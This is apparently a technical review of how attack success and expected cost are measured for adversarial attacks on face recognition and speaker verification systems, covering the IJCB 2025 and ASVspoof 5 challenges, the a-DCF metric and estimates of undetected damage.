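Many researchers take their thresholds from earlier papers. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined thirteen published methods for altering photographs so that face recognition cannot identify the people in them. These methods are meant to protect privacy, but they work as dodging and impersonation attacks. Ten of the thirteen used the same four thresholds, one for each of four recognition models. The thresholds date from 2021 or earlier and have a nominal false match rate of 1%.

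The researchers checked the false match rate on clean photographs. The thresholds gave rates of 0.8% to 2.0% on faces that software had first found, straightened and cropped, and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs, which several of the methods use. Whole photographs of different people resemble each other more because they share backgrounds and framing. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two impersonation methods with corrected thresholds, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

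They also found that a success rate can hide the size of an effect. They ran one dodging attack at several strengths and scored the results twice, once on whole photographs and once on straightened and cropped faces. The success rate was lower on the cropped faces, by 2.7 percentage points for the weakest attack, 22.2 for a medium one and 5.2 for the strongest. However, the average difference in similarity score between the two versions stayed between 0.028 and 0.037. The weakest attack almost never succeeded and the strongest almost always did, so in both cases few scores were close enough to the threshold for a small shift to change the outcome. Papers would be more useful if they included the scores, or success rates at several thresholds, so that operators could look up the result for their own setting.

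### The IJCB 2025 challenge

The 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) held a contest that tested many attacks under the same conditions. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks. Teams submitted recognition models meant to keep working under attack in one track and detectors of altered images in the other.

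The organisers built their attacks on a public ArcFace model that was not in the contest, so every attack on the teams' models was a transfer attack. Teams could train on examples of ten attack methods. The final test used four methods, three of them new to the teams, and included 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. The organisers published no numerical limit on how much an attack could change an image. Two of the methods made obvious changes. One drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other corrupted the most significant part of the pixel values.

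The recognition track ranked models by

$$\text{Robustness score} = (1 - \text{EER}) \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and EER is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The table gives attack success rates for three of the four entries, together with their equal error rates on clean images and their final scores. The fourth entry was nearly identical to Gradient Ascent-0.

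| Measure | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate without attack | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging, corrupted pixel values | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Dodging, gradient attack in patches | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, gradient attack on whole image | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, gradient attack in patches | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
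| Impersonation, gradient attack on whole image | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| Overall attack success rate | 30.8% | 35.4% | 52.5% |
| Robustness score | 0.512 | 0.424 | 0.239 |

Team-Roma won with a FaceNet model that blurred each image before comparing it. Blurring removes much of the fine noise that gradient attacks add, but it does little to remove a black grid. The two crudest methods, neither of which uses gradients, degraded the performance of all the entries the most.

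The robustness score is hard to interpret, however. A system that accepted or rejected people by tossing a coin would have an equal error rate and an attack success rate of 50% each, and would score 0.25. That is better than SaeidUCC's overall score and Team-Roma's score of 0.219 against the black grid. SaeidUCC came first against the grid, with 0.264, even though its model was close to guessing on clean images.

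The equal error rate is also not a setting a bank would choose. At Team-Roma's equal error rate on clean images, the system would accept about one stranger in 24, while NIST's default is one in a million. The paper gives no threshold for the attack success rates, so readers cannot convert them to a stricter setting. The overall rate also depends on how the organisers combined the attacks. Team-Roma's is 30.8%, but the plain average of its six rates is 38.9%. The contest is useful for comparing defences, but it gives little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against a good commercial system.

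### Electromagnetic interference and the "physical attack success" measure

*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, July 2026) reports its results at stated false match rates. Fitzsimmons and Czajka displayed the faces of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed each face for eight seconds with an ordinary Samsung phone, once normally and once with a radio-frequency field beside the phone, which added faint vertical lines to the picture. They measured false non-match rates for seven matchers (the components that compare two faces). The commercial matcher VeriLook does not allow a false match rate above 0.1%.

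Each cell gives the false non-match rate without the attack, then with it.

| Matcher | False match rate 0.1% | False match rate 1% | False match rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% → 7.6% | 7.2% → 7.3% | 3.9% → 6.4% |
| SFace | 6.1% → 8.1% | 7.2% → 7.9% | 6.1% → 7.3% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% → 8.4% | 7.6% → 7.1% | 6.2% → 7.1% |
| buffalo_l | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
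| VeriLook | 0% → 22% | not available | not available |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% → 100% | 0.1% → 98.3% | 0.03% → 73.2% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the attack worked on five of the seven matchers. The evidence is convincing for only two, VeriLook and DINOv3, and DINOv3 is a general-purpose vision model not trained specifically for faces. The changes in the first three rows are probably noise. A looser threshold can't reject more genuine comparisons than a stricter one, yet VGG-Face's clean error rate rises from 5.2% to 7.2% between the first two columns. The researchers used random samples of frames, which may explain the rise. If sampling alone can move the rate by two points, a rise of about two points under attack is weak evidence that the attack worked.

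The paper's main measure of success makes these small changes look much bigger. "Physical attack success" is the share of people whose false non-match rate was higher with the attack than without it:

$$\text{PAS} = \frac{\left|\{n : \text{FNMR}_{n,\text{attack}} > \text{FNMR}_{n,\text{clean}}\}\right|}{N}$$

Here $n$ is a person, $N$ is 50 and FNMR is the false non-match rate. A person whose error rate rises from 5.0% to 5.1% counts as much as one whose rate rises from 0% to 100%, and a person whose rate falls counts only as a failed attack. For GhostFaceNet at a false match rate of 1%, the measure is 54%, although the average error rate fell under attack.

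If the interference had no effect and each person's error rate rose or fell at random, about half of the people would count as successfully attacked. For VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet, the share is between 52% and 58% at every threshold. With 50 people, 58% is 29 people, four more than the 25 expected by chance.

The measure also conflicts with the error rates for DINOv3. At a false match rate of 5%, the measure is 40%, so the error rate did not rise from its starting level close to zero for 60% of people. The average error rate under attack should then be at most about 40%, but the paper reports 73.2%. Either one of these figures is wrong or they describe different sets of frames.

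Another measure in the paper is the share of attacked people whom the system accepted as somebody else. For VGG-Face, this share reached 96% at a false match rate of 5%. But each person could match any of 49 others, so if the comparisons were independent, a clean face would match at least one of them about 92% of the time at that threshold ($1 - 0.95^{49}$). Almost all of the 96% could therefore come from the loose threshold rather than the attack.

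The thresholds are uncertain because Fitzsimmons and Czajka set them using the 1,225 pairs of different people that 50 faces allow. A false match rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one of these pairs, so a single unusually similar pair could have determined the threshold. The genuine comparisons were between attacked frames from the same clip. A phone would compare an attacked frame with a clean stored record, which could be harder to match.

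The VeriLook result is the most relevant to a real operator. Under attack, VeriLook failed to match 11 of the 50 people in any frame of their eight-second clips, so trying again within that time would not have helped. With a sample of 50, the true share could be between about 12% and 36%. Counting the people who can no longer log in would be more informative than counting those whose error rate rose at all.

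### The people in the test and the size of the alteration

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the success rate depends on whose photographs are in the test. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* reports a trial in which ten people wore a printed forehead patch while walking towards a camera. A video frame counted as a success if the model scored a stranger's photograph as more similar to the wearer than the wearer's own. Indoors, this happened in 63.4% of frames for ArcFace and 92.0% for FaceNet when the strangers came from one public photo collection. With a larger collection, the rates were 66.6% and 99.1%, probably because more strangers could score higher by chance.

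This measure has no threshold. A watchlist system that lists everybody who scores above a threshold might still list the wearer, even if a stranger scored higher. Counting frames also makes the sample look larger than it is, since thousands of frames came from only ten people. Even if the patch had worked on all ten, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. ArcFace still identified the wearers correctly in about a third of frames, which might be enough for a camera that raises an alarm after one match.

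The trial with real wearers had no comparison without the patch, but the researchers ran some controls on image files. Against FaceNet, a plain grey rectangle succeeded 15.9% of the time, a strip of someone else's forehead 68.2%, and the adversarial patch 86.4%. Against ArcFace, the figures were 2.3%, 5.7% and 80.7%. The attack on ArcFace therefore depended on the specially designed pattern, while a stranger's forehead was enough for most of the success against FaceNet.

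Kim and colleagues found that the choice of sample had an even larger effect. When they attacked Amazon's service without using its scores, they succeeded 48% of the time on a standard collection of celebrity photographs but 0.01% of the time on FairFace, which has a much wider mix of ethnic groups. They suggest that recognition models agree less about faces that are rare in their training data, so attacks transfer badly between models. When they used the scores, they succeeded 91.5% of the time on the celebrity photographs and 93.9% on FairFace, so testing only the first attack on FairFace would have made the service look safe.

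The permitted size of the alteration matters just as much. In *STYLEAT* (September 2026), Shapira, Cohen and colleagues tested dodging attacks that change a person's apparent age, pose or lighting. They used 372 pairs of photographs from two collections and set the threshold at a false match rate of 1%. They also asked 181 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table compares one undefended model's results on the 216 pairs from one collection with those of the volunteers, who saw pairs from both.

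| Size of the edit | Model recognises the person | Volunteers recognise the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | about 85% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 | 83.8% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 33.2% |

The attack success rate ranges from 6.5% to 60.5%, depending on the size of the edit. At the largest size, two thirds of the human judgements were also wrong, so it is debatable whether the model is making a mistake or the picture now shows a different face. This matters less to an operator, because a person who uploads such a picture avoids recognition either way. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest edits as stress tests rather than realistic attacks. The model did better than the volunteers at every size, so the high success rate is not evidence that it is worse than a human inspector.

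The measured benefit of the paper's defence, which trains the model on edited faces, also depends on these choices. The defence raised the model's accuracy from 70.8% to 84.3% at size 2 on the first collection, but only from 34.6% to 35.3% at size 3 on the second.

### Matchers and liveness checks

A deployed login system usually has a liveness check, often a separate model, meant to detect whether a real person is in front of the camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing such checks, covers presentation attacks, in which someone presents a photograph, screen, mask or similar object to the sensor to interfere with the system. Its main measures are:

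| Measure | What it counts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks with one type of instrument that the check wrongly classifies as genuine | Liveness check |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the check wrongly classifies as attacks | Liveness check |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of impostor attacks with one type of instrument that the system accepts | Whole system |

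The FIDO Alliance uses the last of these measures for certification. To log in as someone else, an attacker has to pass the matcher and the liveness check in the same attempt. Suppose a matcher accepts 80% of a certain kind of mask, and the liveness check passes 5%. The whole system then accepts at most 5% of the masks, and possibly none if those that pass the liveness check don't resemble the target enough to pass the matcher. Testing the matcher alone would overstate the risk by a factor of at least 16.

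The liveness check can help an attacker who wants to lock somebody out, because a rejection by either the check or the matcher is enough. The lines in the interference study might cause a liveness check to reject a genuine user whom the matcher would have accepted. The study could not show this because its faces were on a laptop screen, which a working liveness check should reject with or without interference. Fitzsimmons and Czajka therefore left the check out and measured only matching.

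A stricter liveness check also rejects more genuine users. The detection track of the IJCB challenge shows the same trade-off, although its detectors examined image files, so its error rates don't apply to attacks presented to a camera. The winning detector missed 0.19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean images. A variant of it missed 0.16% and flagged 17%. Another team's detector flagged only 0.4% of clean images but missed 8.7% of attacks. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common attacks are. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the winning detector would flag about 350 clean images for every attack it caught.

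Some attacks pass liveness checks because a real person is in front of the camera and only the picture on file is altered. Kim and colleagues made false profile pictures from their own selfies and uploaded them to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. A researcher then completed each app's live face verification in person. The apps matched the live face to the false picture and awarded verification badges, even where the picture showed someone of a different gender. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, so the result shows that the attack can work on a complete product but not how often it does.

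## Speaker verification in ASVspoof 5 and the expected cost of attacks

In the ASVspoof 5 challenge, researchers ranked speaker verification systems by the expected cost of their decisions. They calculated it from the cost of each kind of error and a stated assumption about what share of callers are attackers.

### Checking the speaker and checking the speech

A speaker verification system compares a caller's voice with a stored recording of the person the caller claims to be and, like a face matcher, gives a similarity score. The score is a poor defence against voice cloning, because a good clone is made to sound like the victim, and current software can make one from a few seconds of the victim's speech. Operators therefore add a spoof detector, which speech researchers call a countermeasure. It scores how likely a recording is to be genuine human speech, whoever is speaking.

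The combined system should accept genuine users and reject both ordinary impostors, who speak in their own voices, and spoofs, which are synthetic or converted speech that imitates the user. The detector does not screen out ordinary impostors because their speech is real, and the verifier is likely to accept a good clone because it sounds like the user.

Designers can require a caller to pass a speaker detector and a spoof detector in turn, merge the two detectors' scores, or train a single network that gives one score. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) tunes the two detectors together, using the ASVspoof 5 data.

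### The challenge and its data

ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, was the fifth in a series of contests that began in 2015. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe its two tracks in *ASVspoof 5*. Track 1 tested spoof detectors on their own, and Track 2 tested complete verification systems in a telephone setting, where the attacker feeds speech directly into the line. These digital attacks are fairly realistic for a phone service, since the speech does not have to pass through a camera or microphone on the operator's side.

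Each track had a closed condition, in which teams could train only on specified data, and an open condition, in which they could also use large speech models pretrained on other recordings. In all, 53 teams took part.

The recordings come from about 2,000 volunteers who read audiobooks aloud at home. Earlier editions mostly used about 100 speakers in a studio. The organisers and outside specialists made spoofs with 32 attack algorithms: eight for training, eight for development and sixteen for the final test. No algorithm appeared in more than one set. The specialists could test their spoofs on surrogate verifiers and detectors and adjust their software accordingly. The organisers then compressed many of the test recordings as phone and internet services do.

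Seven of the sixteen test attacks were adversarial. Each applied the Malafide filter, the Malacopula filter, or both to synthetic speech.

### What the two filters optimise

*Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) attacks the spoof detector by tuning one filter for each speech synthesis algorithm, so that the detector scores the filtered speech as highly as possible for being genuine. The same filter works on new utterances from that algorithm. In tests on older data, filters made against the detector AASIST raised its equal error rate from 0.7% to as much as 13.9%. The same filters raised the rate of another detector, RawNet2, from 3.3% to as much as 23.9%, but the rate of a detector built on a large pretrained speech model never went above 3.6%.

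*Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the verifier. For each combination of victim and synthesis algorithm, the researchers tuned a filter so that the verifier would score the filtered speech as similar as possible to the victim's real voice. They tuned the filters against a verifier called CAM++, used a second verifier to choose the best ones, and found that the filters also worked against a third.

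An attacker may struggle to get past both components, because a filter strong enough to fool the detector can distort the voice so much that the verifier no longer recognises it. Panariello and colleagues think this is why a combined system with the pretrained detector had an error rate of at most 1.6% after the attack, compared with 1.5% before it. Malacopula has the opposite problem, because its filter made nearly all of the older attacks easier for AASIST to detect. Todisco and colleagues warn that this result comes from clean studio recordings, and that the filter's distortions resemble ordinary line noise.

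The ASVspoof 5 organisers aimed Malafide at AASIST, one of the challenge's baseline detectors. They aimed Malacopula at CAM++, which differs from the baseline verifier, so the Malacopula attacks on the baseline verifier were black-box.

### Deriving the expected cost

*a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposed the score for Track 2, the architecture-agnostic detection cost function. It is the average cost of the system's decision on one call.

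Let $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, $\pi_{\text{non}}$ and $\pi_{\text{spf}}$ be the probabilities that a call comes from a genuine user (the "target"), an ordinary impostor (a "non-target") or a spoof. These are the priors, and they add up to 1. A call from a genuine user leads to a loss only if the system rejects it. Such calls therefore add $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, times the share of genuine users rejected, times the cost of a rejection. The same reasoning applies to the other two kinds of caller, where the loss comes from accepting them:

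$$\text{a-DCF}(t) = \pi_{\text{tar}}\,P_{\text{miss}}(t)\,C_{\text{miss}} + \pi_{\text{non}}\,P_{\text{fa,non}}(t)\,C_{\text{fa,non}} + \pi_{\text{spf}}\,P_{\text{fa,spf}}(t)\,C_{\text{fa,spf}}$$

Each $C$ is the cost of one error, and $t$ is the operating threshold. $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the false non-match rate, $P_{\text{fa,non}}$ is the false match rate, and $P_{\text{fa,spf}}$ is the share of spoofs the system accepts. The last term has the same form as operational risk. The first term prevents a system from scoring well by rejecting everyone.

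According to Wang and colleagues, the official priors are 94.05% genuine users, 0.95% ordinary impostors and 5% spoofs. Rejecting a genuine user costs 1 unit, and accepting an impostor or a spoof costs 10. Over 1,000 calls, a system that accepts every call would cost 10 × 9.5 + 10 × 50 = 595 units, and one that rejects every call would cost 940.5.

A raw cost is hard to interpret, so Shim and colleagues divide it by the lower of the costs of these two trivial policies, which here is the 595 units per 1,000 calls from accepting every caller. A system with a normalised cost of 1 is no more useful than that policy.

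### The best threshold and the one actually set

The challenge ranked systems by their minimum cost, which is the cost at the threshold that works best on the test data. Finding this threshold requires knowing which recordings are spoofs. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, and the resulting cost, called the actual cost, can be much higher.

In Track 1, a system's actual cost could be far above its minimum cost. The track used a similar cost with only two classes, genuine and spoofed speech, and the organisers published both the minimum and actual values. In the open condition, team T45 had the lowest minimum cost, 0.075, but an actual cost of 1.0. The official threshold, about −0.64, is meant for log-likelihood ratios, which are negative when a recording is more probable as a spoof than as genuine speech. T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so its system would have accepted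 every recording. Team T27 had a slightly higher minimum cost, 0.094, but an actual cost of only 0.138.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a later evaluation of the entries, shows that a simple rescaling of T45's scores removes most of the problem. The organisers encouraged but did not require teams to submit scores on the right scale, so the 1.0 is mostly due to the missing rescaling. Still, a buyer who installed the system as submitted would have had no protection. The organisers published only minimum costs for Track 2, so all the Track 2 results below are optimistic.

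### The older tandem cost function

Earlier ASVspoof challenges used the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which *t-DCF* (2018) introduced with telephone banking as an example. Like a-DCF, it adds up errors weighted by priors and costs, but it requires separate scores from the verifier and the detector, each with its own threshold, and a caller must pass both. It therefore cannot evaluate a single network or a system that merges the two scores, while a-DCF works for any system that gives one final score.

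The tandem function also assumes that, within each class of caller, the two components make independent decisions. Suppose half of all spoofs come from a good algorithm that passes each component 90% of the time, and half from a bad one that passes each 10% of the time. Each component accepts 50% of spoofs overall, so the assumption implies that 25% pass both. But even if the decisions are independent for each algorithm, 41% pass both, the average of 81% and 1%. The a-DCF avoids this error because it counts the spoofs that the whole system accepts.

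The challenge organisers computed t-DCF with their own verifier instead of each team's, so that it compared only the detectors. t-DCF and a-DCF sometimes ranked systems differently. In the closed condition of Track 2, team T24 beat T47 on a-DCF (0.295 to 0.317) but lost on t-DCF (0.618 to 0.526). Of the six open-condition entries with a t-DCF score, T23 ranked first on that measure but fifth on a-DCF. An operator choosing a complete product would find a-DCF more useful, while t-DCF better suits one buying a detector to add to an existing verifier, provided that verifier resembles the organisers'.

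### How the assumed spoofing prior changes a ranking

Two invented systems have fixed thresholds and use the official costs. System A is strict, and System B is more convenient for genuine users. The lower spoofing prior of 1% keeps the official 99-to-1 ratio of genuine users to ordinary impostors.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users rejected | 5% | 2% |
| Ordinary impostors accepted | 2% | 2% |
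| Spoofs accepted | 2% | 10% |
| Cost per 1,000 calls if 5% are spoofs | 59 | 71 |
| Cost per 1,000 calls if 1% are spoofs | 53 | 32 |

At the official prior, System A's costs are 47.0 for rejected users, 1.9 for impostors and 10.0 for spoofs. System B's are 18.8, 1.9 and 50.0. As spoofs become rarer, System B's cost from accepting them falls, while System A still rejects more genuine users. The two systems have equal total costs when about 3.6% of calls are spoofs, so an operator can choose between them by knowing only whether the share of spoofs is above or below that level.

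The costs matter as much as the prior. If accepting an attacker costs a bank \$2,000 and rejecting a customer costs \$5 in staff time, the ratio is 400 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and the break-even point falls to about 0.09%, or one spoof in roughly 1,080 calls.

The ranking of real systems can also depend on how common spoofing is assumed to be. Shim and colleagues compared two networks on data from an earlier challenge. At a spoofing prior of 5%, the network that was better at rejecting spoofs had the lower normalised minimum cost, 0.022 against 0.027. At 1%, the network that was better at telling speakers apart had the lower cost, 0.042 against 0.058.

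These figures also show that normalised costs are comparable only when they use the same priors and costs. When spoofs became rarer, the first network's normalised cost rose from 0.022 to 0.058, which looks like worse performance, but its expected loss fell from about 13 to 12 units per 1,000 calls. The normalised cost rose because it is divided by the cost of accepting everybody, which fell from 600 to 200.

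### Results of the challenge

The table gives Track 2 results at the official values, with the normalised minimum cost converted back into units per 1,000 calls.

| System | Normalised minimum cost | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' verifier with no spoof detector | 0.687 | 409 |
| Best baseline | 0.574 | 342 |
| Best entry, closed condition | 0.281 | 167 |
| Best entry, open condition | 0.076 | 45 |

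The large pretrained models account for much of the difference between the last two rows. The best open entry's score implies that it accepts no more than 9% of spoofs and rejects no more than 4.8% of genuine users. It could reach either limit only if all of its cost came from that type of error.

Comparing an attack with the same attack after filtering shows what the adversarial filters add. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the challenge data, reports results for both against the baseline systems. The percentages below are equal error rates between genuine users and the attack, so a higher figure means a more successful attack, and at 50% the system does no better than chance. The last two columns give normalised minimum costs for a system that merges the scores of a verifier and AASIST and for one that uses a single network.

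| Attack and filter | Verifier alone | AASIST alone | Merged scores | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS, Malafide | 44.6% → 34.3% | 16.4% → 50.0% | 0.88 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.72 |
| ZMM-TTS, both filters | 44.6% → 41.1% | 16.4% → 42.9% | 0.88 → 0.78 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| ToucanTTS, Malacopula | 27.5% → 37.1% | 17.6% → 27.5% | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| DiffVC, Malacopula | 10.0% → 29.3% | 21.0% → 19.5% | 0.24 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.55 |
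| In-house voice conversion, Malacopula | 15.8% → 34.7% | 31.4% → 27.6% | 0.38 → 0.70 | 0.48 → 0.57 |

Each filter works as intended. With Malafide, AASIST does no better than chance, and Malacopula nearly triples the verifier's error rate on DiffVC, the weakest of these attacks. The effect on a complete system is less predictable. Malafide raises the cost of the single network but lowers the cost of the merged system from 0.88 to 0.74. The detector in the merged system contributed almost nothing on this data (the system's overall cost was 0.681, against 0.687 for a verifier with no detector), so the attacker gained little by fooling it, and the filter made the cloned voice a worse match for the target speaker. Someone who tested only the detector would have wrongly concluded that Malafide made the attack on this system much more dangerous.

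Wang and colleagues also report one case in which the verifier's error rate was higher with Malafide (27.1%) than without it (17.0%), but compression probably caused the increase. The unfiltered attack came from the development data, which had no compression, while the filtered attack came from the test data, some of which was compressed. On the uncompressed part of the test data, the error rate for the filtered attack was 13.3%.

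Wang and colleagues report that, among the better half of the closed-condition entries in Track 2, Malacopula raised the median cost by more than 0.1 for two attacks. Yet the hardest attack for these entries was MaryTTS, an old program that joins snippets of the victim's recorded speech. In the open condition, adversarial attacks lost most of their advantage, and the hardest attack was YourTTS, a freely available voice cloner, used without a filter. A test that used only adversarially optimised speech would have missed the worst attack in both conditions. The crudest attacks also did the most damage in the 2025 face recognition contest.

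### Later tests on other recordings

After the challenge, the organisers asked the teams behind the five best open-condition detectors in Track 1 to test them on other datasets, and four agreed. The four detectors had equal error rates of 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample of the ASVspoof 5 data, 10.4% to 26.6% on samples from the 2015, 2019 and 2021 challenges, and 6.9% to 14.7% on recordings of celebrities and politicians from the internet.

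The attacks in the older challenges were no more advanced, so the detectors had probably learned features specific to the ASVspoof 5 recordings. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The volunteers were all reading audiobooks in English, which is quite different from a customer calling a bank.

This matters as much as the choice of prior when estimating risk, because the cost function multiplies the prior by the share of spoofs accepted. If that share is five times as high on real calls as in the test, the spoofing term is also five times as high, as it would be if spoofs were five times as common.

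### A prior that nobody measured

The most obvious objection to the a-DCF is that its result depends on an assumed spoof rate. The organisers chose 5% to represent a service where spoofs are rare but expensive to miss, and did not derive it from call records. If only one in 10,000 calls to a particular bank is a spoof, the official ranking may be wrong for that bank. A later section covers evidence on how often real attackers try.

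Shim and colleagues accept that the priors are the evaluator's assumptions and not properties of a dataset, but argue that the alternatives contain a hidden assumption of the same kind. One earlier measure pooled ordinary impostors and spoofs and computed a single equal error rate, so their proportions in the test data determined how much each counted. In the Track 2 data, spoofs outnumber all genuine recordings by about four to one, which is unrealistic for calls to a bank. Panariello and colleagues, who used the pooled measure, concede that their figures depend heavily on this proportion. With a-DCF, a critic can replace the assumed 5% with a better number and see whether the ranking changes.

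This is a good reply, but it works only if the critic can redo the calculation. The published Track 2 rankings don't allow that, because they give each entry's minimum cost without the three error rates behind it. The best open entry's cost could have come entirely from rejecting genuine users or entirely from accepting spoofs. If only 1% of calls were spoofs and the threshold stayed the same, the cost would be about 47 units per 1,000 calls in the first case and 9 in the second. For two Track 1 entries, the organisers did plot the cost for spoofing priors from 0.1% to 99.9%. Such curves for every entry would let operators look up the cost at their own spoofing rate.

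The function also rests on the unstated assumption that attackers use each attack in the same proportion as the test, because $P_{\text{fa,spf}}$ is an average over all the spoofed recordings. For the single-network baseline, the minimum cost was 0.32 against one voice cloner, XTTS, and 0.95 against MaryTTS. Attackers who know this would use MaryTTS, and the overall figure of 0.57 would then be far too low. Operators could reduce this problem by giving each attack its own prior and term in the sum.

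An unrealistic prior can do more harm once developers optimise for it. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) describes a system trained directly to minimise the a-DCF, so the chosen priors and costs determine how it trades convenience against security. If a developer trains for 5% spoofs and the real figure is far lower, the system is likely to reject more genuine callers than it should. Moving the threshold afterwards may correct part of this, but the network will still have learned to separate the wrong mix of callers.

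## Estimating the probability of undetected damage

The a-DCF counts every spoof that a system accepts as a loss. In many services, however, a person or another program may still notice the attack and stop it. The bank in the first section assumed that half of successful attacks would go unnoticed. Two papers from neurocat, a company in Berlin, offer better methods. The first, written with Volkswagen, weights different kinds of failure by how likely they are. The second estimates the chance that an attack both succeeds and goes unnoticed.

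### Key risk indicators

Schwerdtner and colleagues divide the conditions that a model will meet into scenarios, such as clear weather, fog or one type of attack. For each scenario, they run the model on sample inputs and use a loss function to estimate the damage from each output. The average damage is that scenario's key risk indicator. The overall risk is a weighted sum,

$$\hat\rho = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat\rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

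where $\hat\rho_i$ is the indicator for scenario $i$ and the weight $\alpha_i$ can reflect how often the scenario occurs.

The weights can decide which model looks safer, as in this invented comparison.

| Scenario | Share of inputs | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 94.9% | 1% | 2% |
| Rain or fog | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Adversarial change | 0.1% | 90% | 30% |

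If every error does the same damage, the weighted risk is 1.5% for model A and 2.3% for model B. A plain average of the three indicators gives 34% for A and 13% for B, which makes B look much safer.

Schwerdtner and colleagues used a plain average when they tried the framework on 20 networks. The networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The loss measured only whether an alteration changed the network's answer. The final ranking therefore doesn't account for how likely each scenario is or how much damage each error does, although the framework allows for both.

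The separate indicators were more informative. Training with a different loss function made networks much more resistant to adversarial changes but left them about as vulnerable as before to random noise, weather and sensor faults. The researchers also keep the result for every input and alteration in a table they call a risk tensor, so an operator who changes the weights or adds a scenario doesn't have to rerun all the old tests.

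For attacks, these indicators measure how often the model gives a different answer. They don't measure whether anyone would notice the alteration.

### Success and escape

Klemenc and Trittenbach take as their main example an upload filter that blocks copyrighted pictures. An attacker alters a protected picture so that the filter lets it through, but a human moderator may still spot the alteration. The attack does damage only if it fools the filter and gets past the moderator:

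$$P^{\text{dam}} = P(\text{Succ},\ \neg\text{Det}) = P(\text{Succ}) \times P(\neg\text{Det} \mid \text{Succ})$$

Here Succ means that the alteration fools the model, and ¬Det means that the human or automatic detector misses it. The second factor covers only successful attacks, as the bank's calculation required.

This is a probability per attack, so the operator still has to find out how often attacks occur.

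The direct way to estimate $P^{\text{dam}}$ is to attack a sample of pictures, show the successful results to moderators, and count how many they miss. This method is sound but slow, because moderators must look at each picture and start again whenever the operator changes the model or adds an attack.

Klemenc and Trittenbach therefore replace the moderators with a detection curve. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that fools the model on input $x$, or infinity if no attack works. Let $\Psi(\tau)$ be the chance that a successful change of size $\tau$ escapes detection. Grouping the successful attacks by size and averaging over the groups gives

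$$P^{\text{dam}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Psi(d(x))\big], \qquad \hat P^{\text{dam}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Psi\big(d(x_i)\big)$$

with $\Psi(\infty) = 0$, because an attack that never fools the model does no damage. People are now needed only to measure $\Psi$, which the operator can reuse for other models in the same application.

The procedure is as follows.

1. Take a sample of the inputs that an attacker would want to alter.
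2. Run every available attack on each input.
3. Discard the results that don't fool the model.
4. Keep the smallest successful change for each input.
5. Look up the chance that a change of that size escapes detection, and count zero if no attack succeeded.
6. Average these chances over all the inputs, including those with a zero.

Step 4 represents the attacker's best choice if smaller changes are harder to notice. The attacker has to rely on size because the method assumes they can't test their pictures on the moderator. If they could, they would look directly for changes that the moderator misses, even large ones.

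### A calculation with five inputs

The following invented example has two attacks. Sizes are the largest change to any pixel, in levels out of 255.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Smallest success | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | fails | 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | fails | fails | none | 0 |

The chances of escape add up to 2.1, so the estimate is 2.1 / 5 = 0.42. Multiplying the two factors in the definition gives the same answer. Attacks succeed on four of the five inputs, a rate of 0.8, and the average chance of escape among those four is 0.525, so the product is 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.42.

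An ordinary attack success rate is a special case of this calculation. A tester who allows changes of up to 8 levels in effect assumes a detector that misses every change up to that size and catches every larger one. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 then count fully and input 4 does not count, which gives 60%. With a limit of 4 levels, the rate is 40%.

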